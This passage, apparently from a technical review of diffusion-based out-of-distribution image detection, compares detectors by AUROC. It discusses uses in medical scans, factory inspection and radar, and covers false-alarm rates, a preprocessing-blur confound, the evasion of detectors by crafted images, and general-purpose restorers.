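| DDPM-OOD | 364 | 0.550–0.559 | 0.575–0.581 |
| GEPC | 8 | 0.616–0.774 | 0.745–0.749 |
| DiffPath | 10 | 0.778–0.792 | 0.776–0.829 |
| Internal snapshots | 1 | 0.887–0.916 | 0.908–0.928 |

A single pass through the network gives much better results than restoring the image with 364 passes. Using only the decoder layer is almost as good, with averages between 0.886 and 0.919 across both sets of models. The result supports Javid and colleagues' claim that the middle of the network contains useful information that is partly lost at the output.

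However, this test is unfair to restoration. In eight of the 12 pairs, the shared model hasn't trained on the ID dataset, and in two it has trained on the OOD dataset instead. A model trained on CIFAR-10 should restore CIFAR-10 photographs better than house numbers of similar complexity, but a detector with house numbers as its ID data needs the opposite. The snapshots avoid this problem because they take their reference values from the ID images, whatever the model trained on. The study therefore gives good evidence that features transfer to new ID datasets better than restoration error does, but weaker evidence about detectors whose model was trained on the ID dataset. In the 12-pair comparison, where DDPM-OOD had a model for each ID dataset, it averaged 0.817.

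### How much labels and outside data still help

Detectors with more information do much better on the hardest pairs. MOOD, which uses ImageNet-21k and its labels as well as ID labels, reached 0.994 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 and 0.983 for the reverse, while DUO reached 0.876 and 0.657. The figures come from different papers, and ImageNet-21k probably includes many of the OOD categories, but neither is likely to explain the gap of more than 30 points on the reverse pair.

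Using a large pretrained network without ID labels gives a less decisive advantage. The detector that restores an ImageNet classifier's features with a small diffusion model reached 0.875 and 0.705 on the same two pairs. DUO, using only unlabelled CIFAR-10 images, equals it on the first pair and trails it on the second. These results give developers with labelled ID images little reason to rely on restoration error for detecting new kinds of object. It is more useful when there are no labels, or when the anomaly is a small fault in an otherwise familiar object.

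### Scans, factory parts and ships

Hospitals could use these detectors to catch scans of the wrong type, which DDPM-OOD did almost perfectly. They could also use them to find disease in scans of the right type, but this is much harder, as the results on fetal brain ultrasound showed.

For lesions and factory defects, the location of the error matters as much as its size. Suppose a 256 by 256 image of a metal part has an error of 0.002 at each normal pixel, or about 131 in total. A scratch that covers 100 pixels with an error of 0.5 each adds 50. If totals for normal parts vary by that much, a detector that uses only the total will miss the scratch. An error map shows the scratch 250 times brighter than its surroundings, so an inspector can see what caused the alarm. This is why methods such as RIAD compare images region by region.

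Unlike the total, the map has the weakness of also highlighting every harmless mistake the restorer made, such as printed text it couldn't predict or healthy tissue it changed. Correcting for the usual error at each position, as Pirnay and Chai do, works only if the parts always lie in the same place.

Other signals can also produce maps. Rouzoumka and colleagues applied GEPC to radar images of the sea, with patches of open water as ID and patches containing ships or their wakes as OOD. They used a diffusion model trained on LSUN's scene photographs, without adapting it to radar. The inconsistency stayed low over open water and was concentrated on the ships and wakes. The task suits the method because open water looks much the same when flipped or shifted, while a ship has a shape and a direction. Rouzoumka and colleagues warn that the method may perform worse on images with a fixed orientation.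 Heng and colleagues also caution that models trained on natural photographs may not suit medical images.

### From AUROC to alarms

If the scores of ID and OOD images follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with DUO's average AUROC of 0.897, set to catch 95 percent of OOD images, also wrongly flags 44 percent of ID images. At an AUROC of 0.999, it flags about 0.3 percent. Real scores don't follow this pattern exactly, but the calculation shows roughly how far an average near 0.9 is from practical use.

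Because OOD images are rare, even a detector with low error rates can raise mostly false alarms. If one part in 1,000 is defective, and a detector catches 95 percent of defects but wrongly flags 5 percent of good parts, it raises about 50 false alarms for each real one. An inspector who keeps finding nothing wrong may well start to ignore the alarms.

A developer can set the false-alarm rate without any OOD images by choosing a threshold that, say, 1 percent of held-out ID images exceed. This takes a fair number of images, because with 500, the number that Javid and colleagues use for calibration, only five exceed the threshold and a few unusual images can shift it considerably. The method doesn't measure how many OOD images the detector will miss.

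The false-alarm rate stays at 1 percent only while new ID images resemble the held-out ones. A new camera, different lighting or stronger image compression can change all the scores even when the subject is the same. Benchmarks rarely reveal this sensitivity, and a detector can even perform better on them because of it.

Heng and colleagues found in their own tests that their detector, DiffPath, had been separating two datasets by blur alone. Their ImageNet model takes images of 64 by 64 pixels, so they had to enlarge CIFAR-10 photographs, which blurs them, and shrink CelebA's faces, which doesn't. With this processing, DiffPath had an AUROC of 0.999 for CIFAR-10 against CelebA. When they first shrank the faces to CIFAR-10's size and then enlarged both sets, the AUROC fell to 0.502. DiffPath's average AUROC over 12 dataset pairs fell from 0.942 to 0.850.

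The same effect may explain why, in the comparison by Javid and colleagues, DiffPath has an AUROC of 0.993 for CIFAR-10 against TinyImageNet but only 0.554 against CIFAR-100. TinyImageNet's photographs are 64 pixels wide and have to be shrunk for the test, while both CIFAR datasets are already the right size. If DiffPath responds to traces of the shrinking, it may also respond when a hospital or factory changes its image software.

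Whether such an alarm is false depends on what the detector is for. A user may want a warning about a new camera if the main model has never been tested with it. But the user can't tell from the score alone whether a change makes the main model unreliable.

### Images made to pass

All these AUROCs come from images that nobody designed to fool the detector. Deliberately getting an OOD image past it is easier than the benchmarks suggest, because the image only has to be one the restorer handles well. Bouman and Heskes found unfamiliar images with almost no error by decoding codes from outside the training data. Making an image plainer can also lower its squared error, and doing so requires no knowledge of the network.

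Someone with access to the network could also adjust an image gradually to lower its score. The randomness of diffusion restoration would slow this down, but averaging over many attempts should help. If a detector combines several signals, an attacker has to control all of them at once. That is probably harder, but AUROC on ordinary images doesn't measure how hard a detector is to attack.

Any detector that reduces an image to a few numbers will give some very different images the same score. A one-number version of DiffPath does not separate CIFAR-10 photographs from their negatives at all, with an AUROC of exactly 0.500. The six-number version reaches 0.994 because it preserves signs, but six numbers still describe only a tiny part of an image with 3,072 values.

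### Restorers trained on everything

A detector needs a restorer that does worse on OOD images, but image restoration is moving towards large models that repair photographs of every kind. In *How far have we gone in Generative Image Restoration?*, Yin, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 restoration and generation models on 354 damaged images, and 56 people rated the results for detail, sharpness, correct content and overall quality.

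Restoration quality depended strongly on the subject. Most models restored animal fur and cartoons acceptably, but they often produced distorted faces in crowds, malformed hands and illegible text. Older models tended to oversmooth images. Diffusion models sometimes did too, but at other times they invented excessive wrinkles, railings or fabric patterns. General-purpose image generators occasionally changed the content, in one case moving a pair of shoes to a completely different position. All types of model had trouble with motion blur, old film, low light and surveillance footage, because too much of the original information was gone.

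Yin and colleagues didn't test OOD detection, but their results suggest that such a restorer's error would reflect how hard a subject is to restore rather than whether the developer's ID images include it. If the ID images were street crowds and the OOD images were animals, the OOD images could easily have the smaller errors. Invented detail could make this worse by raising the error on ID images.

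The restorer's settings would also matter. One settings change in DiffBIR, a diffusion restorer, raised its average rating on hands and feet from 2.59 to 2.82 out of 4 but lowered it on aerial views from 2.40 to 1.80. Adjusting the restorer for better-looking results could therefore change which images seem unfamiliar.

Adapting a broad model to the ID images might recover some of the contrast, and Javid and colleagues suggest light adaptation of large diffusion models as future work. Another option is to keep the broad model but use its internal features instead of its restoration error. With a model trained on ImageNet, the internal snapshots of Rouzoumka and colleagues average 0.962 on small-image pairs, compared with 0.850 for DiffPath. A network that restores both faces and house numbers very well may still have different internal features for them, and a detector can compare those features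 with those of the ID images.
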